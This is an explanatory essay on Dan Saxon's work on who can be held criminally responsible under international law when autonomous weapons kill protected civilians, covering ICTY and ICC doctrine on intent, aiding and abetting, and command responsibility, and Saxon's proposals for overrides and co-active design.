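# Dan Saxon on individual criminal responsibility for harms caused by autonomous weapons

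## Saxon's work and the rules of criminal responsibility it applies

The problem of individual criminal responsibility for autonomous weapons is whom, if anyone, a court can convict under international criminal law when a weapon that chooses its own targets kills people protected by the laws of war. Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone over a contested town to destroy enemy vehicles, and the drone fires on a convoy of families leaving the town. An operator switched the drone on, a tactical commander chose it for the mission, a general had authority over both, engineers wrote its software and an official approved its purchase, but none of them chose the convoy as a target. Dan Saxon, an American lawyer and former war crimes prosecutor, has written since the mid-2010s about which of these people a court could convict, and when it could convict none of them.

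The term "autonomous weapon" has competing definitions. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, adopts that of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, so the operator in the example might have sat at a screen with an abort button throughout. British military doctrine, as Saxon reports it, uses a much stricter definition. An autonomous system must understand higher-level intent and match a human's awareness of the situation, and a weapon that follows fixed rules in response to its sensors counts only as automated. Under the American definition, Saxon could write in 2016 that fully autonomous offensive weapons were already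 in use, and gave the British Brimstone missile as an example.

### Career and publications

Saxon spent nearly thirty years investigating and prosecuting international crimes. According to Leiden University's staff page *Dan Saxon*, twelve of those years were at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council set up in 1993, including the last four as a senior prosecutor. Saxon advised the UN Commission of Inquiry for Syria in 2011 and 2012 and taught international law at Leiden from 2013 to 2017. Saxon then served as senior legal adviser to the Specialist Prosecutor's Office for Kosovo in The Hague until 2022, before returning to Leiden.

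Tribunal records confirm that Saxon was a prosecution lawyer in two trials. The judgment in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008) lists Saxon first among the prosecution lawyers. The ICTY's information sheet on the trial of General Momčilo Perišić, the wartime chief of the Yugoslav army's General Staff, lists Mark Harmon and then Saxon (*Podaci o predmetu (IT-04-81) Momčilo Perišić*). The central question in both trials was how far guilt extends beyond the people who fire the weapons, which is also the difficulty with the drone.

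Saxon has made the argument about autonomous weapons in three places. The first is "Autonomous Drones and Individual Criminal Responsibility", a chapter in *Drones and responsibility*, edited by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2016). That volume grew out of a conference in Delft in spring 2014 and was published in July 2016. Saxon's dissertation followed that December, and its seventh chapter deals with international criminal law. Saxon returned to the subject in the sixth chapter of *Fighting Machines* (University of Pennsylvania Press, 2021). The publishers sell the 2016 chapter and the 2021 book, but the dissertation is free in Leiden's repository, so any reader can check its reasoning and sources.

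Criminal law is only one part of that dissertation. Saxon's central argument is that people erode human dignity, and with it international law, when they hand complex value judgments over to machines. He also warns against relying on prosecutions alone, since a trial comes after the deaths, and wants the rules on state responsibility to work alongside them. In the seventh chapter, he therefore asks how much criminal law can do and where its role should end, which is a narrower question than a reader might expect from a prosecutor.

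### The act and the guilty mind

A crime under international law has two parts. The *actus reus* is the physical act or omission, such as launching the drone or ordering its launch. The *mens rea* is the required state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. The families' deaths do not by themselves prove either. The laws of war allow some attacks that the attacker expects to kill civilians, as long as the expected deaths are not excessive. The prosecutor therefore has to show that this attack was unlawful and then connect it to a particular person's conduct and state of mind.

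Saxon relies on the ICTY's 2006 appeal judgment in the case of Mladen Naletilić and Vinko Martinović for the requirement of a guilty mind. Under that judgment, an accused must at least have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, and a conviction without *mens rea* would violate the presumption of innocence. Saxon takes the underlying idea, that people are not personally to blame for what they did not in any way intend, from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R v. Finta* (1994). The rule protects innocent operators but also makes prosecution harder. It creates the difficulty with autonomous weapons, because a machine can now carry out the last step in a killing without any human having that particular killing in mind.

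International courts recognise two general kinds of responsibility. Direct responsibility is guilt for one's own contribution to a crime, for example by committing, planning or ordering it. Command (or superior) responsibility is the guilt of a superior who had control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

Saxon's 2008 case involved one defendant charged with direct responsibility and another charged only with command responsibility. On 12 August 2001, Macedonian police, supported by the army, attacked the ethnic Albanian village of Ljuboten. Six village men died of gunshot wounds during the operation, and a seventh died the next day after severe mistreatment. The prosecution accused Johan Tarčulovski, a police officer in the president's security unit, of choosing the men for the attack, deciding its timing and targets, and ordering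 it. It charged Ljube Boškoski, the interior minister, with failing to punish the police who carried out the crimes, but not with committing the crimes or failing to prevent them. The judges sentenced Tarčulovski to twelve years and acquitted Boškoski, and the Appeals Chamber upheld both results. SENSE, a news service that covered the tribunal, reported that Judge Liu wrote a separate opinion finding it "acutely troubling" that a superior could do effectively nothing and still escape conviction.

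In the drone case, the operator and the tactical commander could bear direct responsibility, and the general could bear command responsibility. A defendant who was far from the killing can still be convicted, but their state of mind is harder to prove. Perišić, for example, had spent most of the war in an office in Belgrade. In an interview in *The loneliest place in the world* (Bongers and Meijer, 2014), Saxon recalled finding a way to prove what Perišić knew by using television reports from besieged Sarajevo. The reports showed heavy machine guns firing on houses day and night. Stations everywhere had broadcast the pictures, so Saxon reasoned that Perišić must have seen them too.

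The trial judges assessed Perišić's knowledge of each crime separately. According to the ICTY sheet, a majority found that he knew of the attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, and knew that murders and expulsions were very likely once Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica. But all three judges agreed that the evidence did not show that he could reasonably have foreseen the systematic extermination of thousands of people there, and they acquitted him on that count. A prosecutor in the drone case would also have to address the commander's knowledge crime by crime, because a commander who knows that a drone may hit the wrong truck does not necessarily know that it will attack a column of fleeing families.

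The trial judges sentenced Perišić to 27 years in 2011. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2013 because it found no proof that he had specifically directed the army's help towards crimes or had effective control over the soldiers who shelled Zagreb. A differently composed appeal bench rejected the "specific direction" requirement a year later. Saxon had therefore seen a conviction overturned on grounds of conduct and control, even though the trial judges had largely agreed with the prosecution about what Perišić knew.

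The ICTY and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which applies the Rome Statute of 1998, differ on how much an accused must have foreseen, and this difference may decide a case involving a weapon that behaves unpredictably. According to Saxon's account of ICTY case law, a person who committed a crime had the necessary state of mind if he or she intended it or was aware of a substantial likelihood that it would follow from the conduct. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. The ICC's judges have read it as covering two situations, one in which the accused knows that the act will bring about the crime and means it to, and another in which the accused does not aim at the crime but is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of Thomas Lubanga in 2012, the court held that Article 30 excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a term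 continental lawyers use for foreseeing a possible result and going ahead regardless.

Invented numbers can show the gap between "substantially likely" and "will occur". Suppose tests showed that the drone mistook buses for troop carriers on one mission in twenty, and the tactical commander read the results and launched it anyway. Under the ICTY's rule, the prosecutor could at least argue that one in twenty was a substantial likelihood, given what was at stake, and the judges would have to decide. Under Article 30, the commander would probably have a good defence, because the drone would make no such mistake on nineteen missions out of twenty, so the deaths did not follow in the ordinary course of events. The defence would be weaker for an officer who ordered two hundred such missions, since about ten mistaken attacks would be expected, but the prosecutor would still have to use a forecast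 about the whole campaign to prove the officer's state of mind about a single strike.

The stricter rule is more likely to matter in future, because the ICTY could try only crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia since 1991. A strike by an autonomous drone elsewhere would have to come before the ICC or some other court. The Rome Statute sets a lower threshold for military commanders charged as superiors, which covers those who negligently failed to find out what their forces were doing. This threshold does not apply to the operator, and it applies to the officer who sent the drone only if that officer is also on trial for the crimes of subordinates.

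### The claim that nobody is responsible

Saxon had to answer an argument that began in moral philosophy. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous weapon committing an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime, and asked who could be held responsible: the people who designed or programmed the machine, the officer who ordered its use, or the machine itself. Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the programmers for the machine's choices, because they set out to build something that would make its own. The officer is not to blame either, Sparrow argues, because "the autonomy of the machine implies that its orders do not determine its ..." (quoted in the introduction to *Drones and Responsibility*). And no one can really punish a machine. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and regards Sparrow's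 paper as its fullest statement.

Sparrow adds the premise that it is permissible to fight a war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths that result, and concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no one can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. But one can deny that a war is unjust whenever some deaths in it are nobody's fault, and Saxon eventually accepts that a few such cases are tolerable. One can also deny that the officer escapes responsibility. Orders do not determine what soldiers do either, yet the ICTY's law allowed the conviction of a person who gave an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. However, when a soldier commits the crime, the soldier can always be tried too, whereas with the drone the case against the officer may be the only one.

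In April 2015, just before a UN meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a legal version of the claim in a 38-page report, *Mind the Gap*. The report argued that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. According to Harvard Law School's summary, there are significant hurdles to liability under both criminal and civil law, and leaving them in place would mean no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims. "Gap" has since become the usual name for the problem. An accountability gap is a case in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person meets the conditions for criminal guilt.

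Human Rights Watch and Sparrow reach similar conclusions from different premises, and only Human Rights Watch's premises concern what courts can do. Saxon cites *Mind the Gap* and does not deny that accountability gaps exist. The disagreement is over how many cases fall into these gaps and what makes the number grow. Saxon attributes the growth more to speed than to autonomy itself. An operator who watches the convoy on a screen for ten seconds and lets the drone fire has a state of mind about those people that a prosecutor can try to prove. If the drone finds and attacks the convoy within microseconds, the operator learns of the families only after they are dead, and Saxon concedes that proving *mens rea* may then be impossible.

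Saxon argues that autonomous weapons will bring no dramatic new accountability gap, although a limited one exists. This gap will become harder to contain as the weapons get faster, unless states insist on what Saxon calls co-active design. A weapon designed this way depends on people for complex judgments and operates slowly enough for people to make them.

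## When commanders and operators are themselves guilty of an unlawful attack

Saxon lists six ways a person can be directly responsible for a crime involving an autonomous weapon: committing, planning, ordering, instigating, aiding and abetting, or attempting it. Committing, planning and ordering matter most for the operator and the tactical commander in the convoy example. Aiding and abetting extends to whoever supplied the drone.

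### Whose attack it is

A person commits a crime by taking a physical or otherwise direct part in it, alone or with others. It is clear who attacked when a soldier fires a rifle, but less clear with the drone, because the operator only switched it on and the software picked the convoy. Halajová, in *Individual Criminal Responsibility for War Crimes* (2020), accepts that an operator commits a war crime by telling the weapon to attack civilians, or by deploying one that carries a banned chemical agent. But Halajová argues that this form of responsibility does not apply if the weapon selects a civilian by itself, because no human perpetrator intended that attack.

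Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, analyses the crime differently. The war crime of attacking civilians consists of an act, directing or launching an attack, and a circumstance, that the people attacked are civilians. The operator who launches the drone performs the act, whatever the software does next. If the drone then hits families, the circumstance is also present, even if a malfunction caused the drone to hit them. The same would be true of an ordinary missile with a broken guidance system.

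Gaeta rejects the possible objection that "directing" an attack against civilians means aiming it at them. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which breaks each offence into its components, lists the directing of the attack and the civilian status of its object separately. She argues that this would make little sense if directing already meant aiming.

Gaeta's argument about the act is more convincing than Halajová's. Halajová's objection still holds as a point about intention, and Gaeta agrees that the real dispute is about intention. Saxon assumes with little discussion that the strike is the act of the people who launched it and goes straight to their state of mind. Gaeta's analysis supports that assumption, which Saxon's account needs.

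### Planning and ordering

An officer plans a crime by designing conduct that others later carry out, and orders one by using a position of authority to make someone act. The ICTY required the plan or order to contribute substantially to the crime. It also applied its usual standard that the officer must have intended the crime or been aware of a substantial likelihood that it would be committed. An order needs no particular form, and a prosecutor can prove it from circumstantial evidence, which in the drone case might include the search area and target types that the tactical commander approved. The Rome Statute does not mention planning, which continental legal systems rarely treat as a separate form of guilt, but Saxon notes that the statute's rules on assisting a crime cover most of the same conduct.

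Ordering does not fit autonomous weapons neatly, because it requires that the person who receives the order goes on to commit the crime. The tactical commander gives the order to the operator, and if the operator honestly believes that the drone will attack only military vehicles, it is doubtful that the operator has committed any crime. The Rome Statute offers a way around this problem because it also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even someone innocent. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), describes a proposal to extend this idea to the weapons themselves, as "unwitting intermediaries", and credits it to Gaeta. Gaeta's 2024 essay more directly treats the user of the weapon as the attacker, so no intermediary is needed.

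Instigation covers anyone who prompts a crime, even without authority over the person who commits it. Several people can share responsibility for a crime committed under a common plan. The ICC requires an essential contribution from each of them, whereas the ICTY required a significant one. Saxon's example is a commander who provides an autonomous weapon for the group to use in its crimes. The Rome Statute also punishes attempts once the accused has taken a substantial step beyond preparation. An officer who deliberately sent the drone after the families would therefore be guilty even if a colleague shut it down in time.

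### Supplying the weapon

The law on aiding and abetting was in dispute when Saxon was writing, as a result of his own case against Momčilo Perišić. In 1999 the ICTY's appeal judges described an aider's acts as "specifically directed" to assist a crime. Ten years later another appeal bench remarked that specific direction was not an essential ingredient, and the Perišić trial judges relied on that remark. A majority convicted Perišić because he had knowingly and substantially contributed to the crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica.

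According to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013), the appeal judges treated the 2009 remark as a passing comment and held that specific direction was still required. They reasoned that other evidence would often show what the help was for if the accused was close to the crime, but that the prosecutor had to prove this separately if he was far away, as Perišić was. The Bosnian Serb army also carried out lawful operations, which the seconded soldiers and supplies could have supported. The judges accepted that the scale of the aid and Perišić's knowledge of the crimes were evidence of what the aid was for, but thought it reasonable to infer that he had been helping the war effort in general. Judge Liu dissented.

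A post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Why the ICTY's "Specifically Directed" Requirement Is Justified* (2013), defended the result. It argued that without the requirement, anyone who helps an organisation while knowing that it commits crimes has the guilty mind of an accomplice, even if the organisation also does lawful things. Coco and Gal called the judges' approach controversial in *Losing Direction*.

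The specific direction requirement lasted less than a year. In January 2014, in the case of Nikola Šainović and others, a different appeal bench reviewed the earlier judgments and customary international law and "unequivocally" rejected it, with Judge Tuzmukhamedov dissenting. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, an entry in the database of the court that took over the ICTY's remaining work, reproduces the key passages. Under the ruling, aiding means giving practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, and the aider must know that it assists the crime. ICTY appeal judges followed this ruling twice in 2015, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone had also declined to require specific direction. Saxon concluded that the requirement was gone "for now".

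Suppose an officer sends fifty autonomous drones to an allied army after reading that the ally uses such drones to attack markets. Under the Perišić ruling, the officer could answer that the ally also needed drones to destroy tanks. Under the Šainović ruling, that answer would not help if the drones had a substantial effect on the attacks on markets and the officer knew they were assisting those attacks. Some suppliers would be guilty under either ruling. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted two men who had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS, despite their argument that it was for lawful uses. The Perišić judges pointed to evidence in that case that the defendants had arranged for SS units to learn how to kill people with the gas. An officer who taught the ally's operators to set the drones to target shoppers would be in a similar position.

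At the ICC, Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and most of the court's judges have taken this to require more than knowledge. A post on the blog Rethinking SLIC, *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court*, argues that the purpose requirement matters less than people think. A prosecutor can instead use Article 25(3)(d), which covers a person who contributes to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. National courts can also try suppliers. *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes* discusses two Dutch businessmen, van Anraat and Kouwenhoven, whom courts convicted of aiding war crimes in Iraq and Liberia.

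All these rules apply only if somebody else commits a crime. If the ally's drones hit a market because of a software fault, and nobody in the allied army intended or accepted this, the supplier has not aided a crime, even if it knew about the fault.

### The commander who knows the weapon is inadequate

Saxon's easy case is a tactical commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon where it cannot comply with the laws of war. If the commander knows that civilians are present in a crowded city, sends the weapon in anyway, and civilians die, Saxon considers the commander guilty of a war crime. A commander who plans or orders the mission knowing the weapon is inadequate is guilty too.

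This case is easier to make at the ICTY than at the ICC. In 2003 the ICTY convicted General Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. According to the tribunal's digest, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. They also held that an attack that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction may qualify as an attack on civilians, and Saxon's commander fits that description almost exactly.

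Gaeta explains that at the ICC the prosecutor must prove intent about the civilians as well as about the attack. The Rome Statute separately criminalises launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, but only in wars between states. A commander in a civil war who did not care whom the drone hit might therefore have a defence at the ICC that would have failed at the ICTY. Gaeta cites the legal scholar Marta Bo, who thinks the court must either interpret "intentionally" attacking civilians to include serious forms of risk-taking or accept that most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under its Statute. Saxon describes the ICC's stricter standard but does not apply it to his easy case.

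### The duty to understand the weapon

Saxon argues that commanders cannot avoid accountability through ignorance of a system's capabilities, for example by saying that nobody had explained a drone's weaknesses. He predicts that commanders will have to understand these weapons well before they can lead units that use them. He relies on the test that the ICTY used in Galić to decide whether an attack was proportionate. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test depends on what the person could have expected before the attack, not on what became clear only afterwards.

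Saxon also quotes Air Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, a former commander of British forces in Iraq, who told a Chatham House conference in 2014 that autonomous weapons are no different from other new weapons. Burridge argued that because commanders answer for the weapons they deploy, they "won't take their reliability as a matter of trust", and he concluded that there is no accountability gap.

This is a good description of professional responsibility. An army can remove a commander who did not bother to learn how a weapon works, but a court cannot necessarily convict that commander of a war crime. The Galić judges used a reasonable-person standard to decide whether an attack was disproportionate, but they also required proof that the accused launched it wilfully and knew of the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. A commander who carelessly left the test report unread could fail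 the reasonable-person standard and still be acquitted for lack of knowledge. A commander who heard that the report was alarming and chose not to open it would be in a worse position, since that looks more like recklessness.

Saxon writes that criminal responsibility "should accrue" when commanders clearly fail to consider the targeting rules, or disregard the need for people and machines to work together on complex tasks, and serious violations follow. This is a reasonable view of what the law ought to be, but it goes too far as a reading of Galić if it includes commanders who were only careless.

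### The reasonable commander

In Saxon's hard case, a tactical commander properly selects lawful targets, chooses a suitable weapon and programs it with care, but the weapon still attacks civilians. Saxon finds the commander not criminally guilty because the commander had no criminal intent. Under Gaeta's analysis, the commander performed the act of attacking and the people hit were civilians, but the commander neither intended to attack civilians nor knew that this was happening.

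Many commanders fall between this one and the one who knowingly sends an inadequate weapon. They partly trusted the machine, and their state of mind is difficult to prove. Saxon draws on Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, who uses the term "moral buffer" for the sense of distance that a computer interface creates between users and the results of their actions. People under stress tend to rely on the computer, and may then feel less responsible for what it does. Saxon expects this risk to grow as the software improves. He thinks it will be especially high in armed forces that require only an "appropriate level of human judgment", because commanders can use the prescribed level as an excuse not to ask whether this weapon has enough human oversight on this mission.

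Moral buffering can affect a trial in two ways. An operator may see children on the screen and let the drone fire because the decision feels like the computer's. That operator knows the facts that make the attack criminal, and feeling less responsible is no defence. Another operator may see blurred shapes and sincerely believe they are soldiers because the software has labelled them that way. That operator does not know that they are civilians. Under the Galić ruling, a prosecutor in a case of doubt would have to show that no reasonable person could have believed they were combatants, and the software's good record would help the defence. Both operators might later say that they trusted the system, so the court would have to decide whether the accused knew the targets were civilians.

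### A drone that is wrong 2% of the time

It can be hard to say what a commander knows, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a drone misidentifies 2% of its targets, each error is independent of the others, and every error means an attack on civilians. The chance of at least one wrong attack in *n* engagements is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one engagement, about 33% for 20 and about 98% for 200. On average, 200 engagements would include four wrong attacks.

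The ICTY's standard of "substantial likelihood" specifies no percentage. Judges might well find 2% too low to convict an operator who launched the drone once, 33% arguable and 98% more than enough. The officer who ordered all 200 engagements would then be in more danger of conviction than an operator who launched one of them, because a single order can cover a whole campaign and the prosecutor can ask what the officer expected to happen in carrying it out. But the officer has to expect a crime, and a mistaken attack is not a crime unless somebody has the guilty mind for it. The officer could also argue that human pilots make the same mistake 5% of the time, so using the drone was the more careful choice.

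An officer who orders 200 engagements, believing before each one that the target is 98% likely to be military, can be almost certain that at least one will go wrong. At the ICC, that near-certainty probably does not help the prosecutor. The Rome Statute asks whether the accused knew that something "will occur in the ordinary course of events" when it deals with the consequences of an act. On Gaeta's analysis, however, the civilian status of the people attacked is a circumstance, and the accused must be aware that a circumstance exists. Adding up the engagements does not change what the officer believes about any one of them. Because the Statute defines the crime by what the attack is directed against, each attack should probably be judged separately, in which case the ICC would acquit.

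Prosecutors do sometimes charge a whole campaign of attacks, as in the case against Galić, which concerned "a protracted campaign of shelling and sniping". According to the ICTY's summary, the defence blamed some of the casualties on targeting errors and stray bullets. A long series of attacks can be good evidence of intent, because it is harder to believe that so many civilians died by accident. In the drone campaign, the series would be evidence against intent, since 196 correct attacks and four wrong ones look like the work of an imperfect machine.

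The officer's position changes once reports of the errors come in. If all four wrong attacks hit buses, the errors are not independent, and the risk on a road full of buses may be far higher than 2%. Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that identical autonomous weapons are likely to share any software flaw, so replacing the drone would not help. An officer who knows about the buses and sends another drone down the same road is close to Saxon's easy case. A prosecutor would therefore learn more from the reports that reached the officer than from the average error rate.

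### Weapons that nobody can predict

The illustration assumes that somebody has measured the error rate. Zamani considers weapons whose behaviour is much harder to foresee, because they learn, misinterpret sensor data or malfunction, and because even their developers may be unable to explain a particular output. Zamani argues that a commander's decision may well have caused the deaths, but that legal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is harder to prove when the weapon is less predictable. The problem is worse at the ICC, which excludes recklessness.

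The argument seriously challenges Saxon's duty to understand the weapon, since a commander cannot be expected to know what the engineers do not. Zamani reports a proposal by Jonathan Kwik to train commanders rigorously in a system's specific limits, so that they do not act on a vague sense that something might go wrong. This would help with limits that someone has discovered. For the others, the commander can know only that the weapon is unpredictable. But a person who knows this and releases the weapon into a crowded street is taking a risk with the lives of the people there. The ICTY's law could treat this as recklessness. At the ICC it would probably not be enough, and there Zamani's pessimism is better founded than Saxon's confidence that no dramatic new gap will appear.

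Actual trials offer little guidance. In August 2025 Zamani still relied on scholars' proposals and older cases about human forces, and cited no prosecution for a strike by an autonomous weapon. Gaeta's example of a conviction comes from road traffic. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles at high speed and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people, and a court convicted the driver. Gaeta suggests that Autopilot made little difference to the driver's guilt because the driver still had a duty to watch the road. An operator supervising a drone with an abort button has a comparable duty. However, the war crime of attacking civilians requires at least recklessness, while traffic law can punish a driver for carelessness.

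## When superiors answer for crimes their subordinates commit with autonomous weapons

The general in the convoy example neither launched the drone nor ordered the mission, so a prosecutor would probably rely on command responsibility. In Saxon's cases, the superior is responsible for a human officer who misuses the weapon. Suppose a tactical commander deliberately sends autonomous drones against a market, and a senior commander learns of it. The senior commander must stop the attacks and punish the tactical commander, just as if the weapon were a howitzer.

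### What the prosecutor has to prove

ICTY law has three requirements for superior responsibility. The first is effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish what subordinates do. Saxon takes this standard from the 2001 appeal judgment in the Čelebići case, which concerned crimes against detainees in a Bosnian prison camp. The 2005 trial judgment in the case of Sefer Halilović, a senior officer in the Bosnian army, lists signs of control such as official position, power to give orders and actual tasks. Under that judgment, control must be shown by evidence, and a title is not enough. The judges acquitted Halilović because the prosecution had not proved that he had effective control over the killers. More than one superior can be guilty for the same subordinate's crimes, including superiors far up the chain of command.

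The second requirement is that the superior knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were about to commit crimes or had already done so. According to the 2008 appeal judgment against Pavle Strugar, a general convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik, a superior has reason to know once "sufficiently alarming" information is available. Saxon adds, citing Čelebići, that a court may presume knowledge if the superior had the means to find out and deliberately did not.

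The ICC's lower threshold for military commanders is that they "should have known". A 2009 decision in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, interpreted this as a duty to find out, whether or not any information had reached the commander. If a general never asked for reports on drone strikes and none arrived, the ICTY would probably acquit because nothing alarming was available, unless the general was deliberately avoiding the truth. The ICC could convict for negligence. A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, has more protection at the ICC, where the prosecutor must show that the minister knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

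The third requirement is that the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. Under the Halilović judgment, necessary measures are those that show a genuine attempt to prevent or punish, and reasonable measures are those within the superior's actual power. Depending on the circumstances, they include opening an investigation, issuing orders and making sure troops follow them, disciplining the offender, or reporting the matter to prosecutors. A superior who lacks the legal authority to act must still do what is materially possible.

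The ICC also requires that the crimes resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Saxon, following the 2009 Bemba decision, takes this to mean that the failure must have increased the risk of the crimes.

Courts disagree about what the superior is guilty of. In Halilović, the judges held that a commander is responsible for failing to act, "not as though he had committed the crime himself", and that this responsibility is proportionate to the gravity of the subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute instead makes commanders responsible for the crimes themselves. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, prefer the Halilović approach because it punishes commanders only for their own fault. Both approaches require a subordinate to have committed a crime.

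### What the general could have known

Saxon expects that commanders will struggle to persuade a court that they did not know how their subordinates were using autonomous weapons. An armed force that can afford such weapons can also afford to monitor them constantly, and a competent commander uses every available means to watch subordinate units. Saxon would require every autonomous weapon to be designed with real-time monitoring. He thinks it should then make little difference whether the court applies the "had reason to know" or the "should have known" standard.

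A superior's distance from the crimes has traditionally helped the defence. The 2009 Bemba decision repeated an ICTY ruling that the further away a superior is, the more additional evidence the prosecutor needs to prove knowledge. Bemba's troops were in the Central African Republic, but the judges found evidence that he spoke directly to his commanders there, had a regular reporting system and followed the international news. Saxon argues that modern communications and electronic records make distance matter less for all superiors. He mentions the photograph of President Obama and his staff following the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden from the White House. If the general's headquarters has a log showing who opened which video and when, the prosecutor may need little other evidence of what the general knew.

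But the same systems can collect so much data that a superior misses evidence of a crime. Saxon concedes that a vast supply of information does not guarantee that a superior knows any particular fact, or even had reason to know it. He quotes Mary Cummings, who thinks that command technology has "outpaced human reasoning capabilities". Suppose the general's force keeps 200 drones in the air around the clock, all recording video, and 40 seconds of one day's footage show an attack on a market. The drones record 4,800 hours of video a day, and 600 people would have to work eight-hour shifts to watch it all.

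At the ICTY, the prosecutor could argue that the clip was available to the general. The defence would reply that the clip could not have alarmed anyone because nobody had found it. At the ICC, the judges could ask whether the general was negligent in not having staff review every strike that hit people, a far smaller task than watching everything. Saxon's two observations therefore fit together better under the ICC's rule, which lets a court examine how the general organised the search for information. Under the ICTY's rule, a general might benefit from having badly organised records.

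### Measures, and the duty to switch the weapon off

The appeal in Bemba's case has made the third requirement more important than it was when Saxon wrote. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016 for murder, rape and pillage by his troops, but the appeal judges acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that some of the criminal acts fell outside the charges, and that the trial judges had made serious errors in finding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. It said that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not list, in hindsight, what he might have done. The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a remote commander whose troops were in a foreign country.

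Bemba's acquittal did not overturn the 2009 statement about distance and knowledge, and it left open how closely the superior's failure must be connected to the crimes. But it weakened Saxon's suggestion that remoteness no longer matters much. A general may know everything that happens abroad and still be unable to interview witnesses or arrest a suspect there. With an autonomous weapon, however, an override may work equally well from any distance. If the drone has a working override, a general on another continent can use it, and the difficulties that helped Bemba would be a poor excuse for not using it.

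Saxon stresses this difference between weapons and soldiers. Engineers can design a drone so that a superior can take control of it or shut it down, although some cyber weapons may be impossible to recall once released. He wants the legal review of new weapons to require an override. Using it would then be a necessary and reasonable measure when a subordinate misuses the weapon, and a superior who fails to use it should be criminally liable.

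In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected to relying on human overrides. He argued that robots may make decisions in nanoseconds and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them, which leaves the human out of the loop in practice. Saxon accepts that this can happen but replies that the commander must still deactivate or override the weapon as soon as practicable after becoming aware of its misuse.

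This reply is sound for a drone that circles for an hour and attacks repeatedly, but much weaker for a swarm that destroys a market in four seconds and has no ammunition left. The override is useless by then, and the general can only punish the officer who released the swarm and prevent that officer from using another. Saxon's reply also does not answer the second part of the objection. The duty begins when the superior becomes aware of the misuse, and a superior who cannot see why the drone picked a target may take some time to realise that it is attacking the wrong people.

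### Slowing the weapon down

Saxon's answer to the problem of speed is co-active design, which makes the weapon depend on people for complex judgments. In his dissertation's conclusion, he says such judgments arise, for example, in weighing military advantage against civilian harm, fighting in cities and providing security in prisoner-of-war camps. He would allow the machine more freedom in close combat far from civilians, or in combining intelligence data. In the market case, the drone would have to stop and wait for a person to assess the crowd.

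The pause before an attack gives the operator time to notice a mistake and the general time to intervene. Saxon links it to "tactical patience", a military term for delaying the use of force until the commander understands the situation better. The pause also gives lawyers, and occasionally courts, time to review operations while the fighting continues. A person then decides on any attack, and a court can examine that decision.

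To preserve that evidence, Saxon wants designers to build in an electronic record of the commander's decisions. It would state:

- the target, and the expected location of a moving one
- the expected civilian injuries and damage to civilian property
- the military advantage the commander hoped to gain
- any precautions the commander took
- what the commander could foresee about the weapon's capabilities

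Saxon thinks that requiring commanders to complete the record would make them more careful, and that a more interdependent design would leave a larger electronic "footprint". The record could also help an innocent commander. If an officer carefully checked an apparently empty road and then recorded an estimate of no civilian injuries, that entry would support a defence of honest mistake. But if the officer made the same entry for fifty consecutive strikes on crowded markets, it would suggest that the officer wasn't really estimating injuries, and a general who received all fifty entries would find it hard to claim ignorance.

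Saxon prefers to secure human involvement through weapon design rather than verbal standards. US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Saxon discussed how to interpret that phrase in "A Human Touch", a chapter in a 2016 volume on autonomous weapons. In the dissertation, he predicts that such standards will be ineffective, including "meaningful human control", a phrase that many campaigners and governments use. Wording does not slow the weapon down, and it can worsen the moral buffering described earlier.

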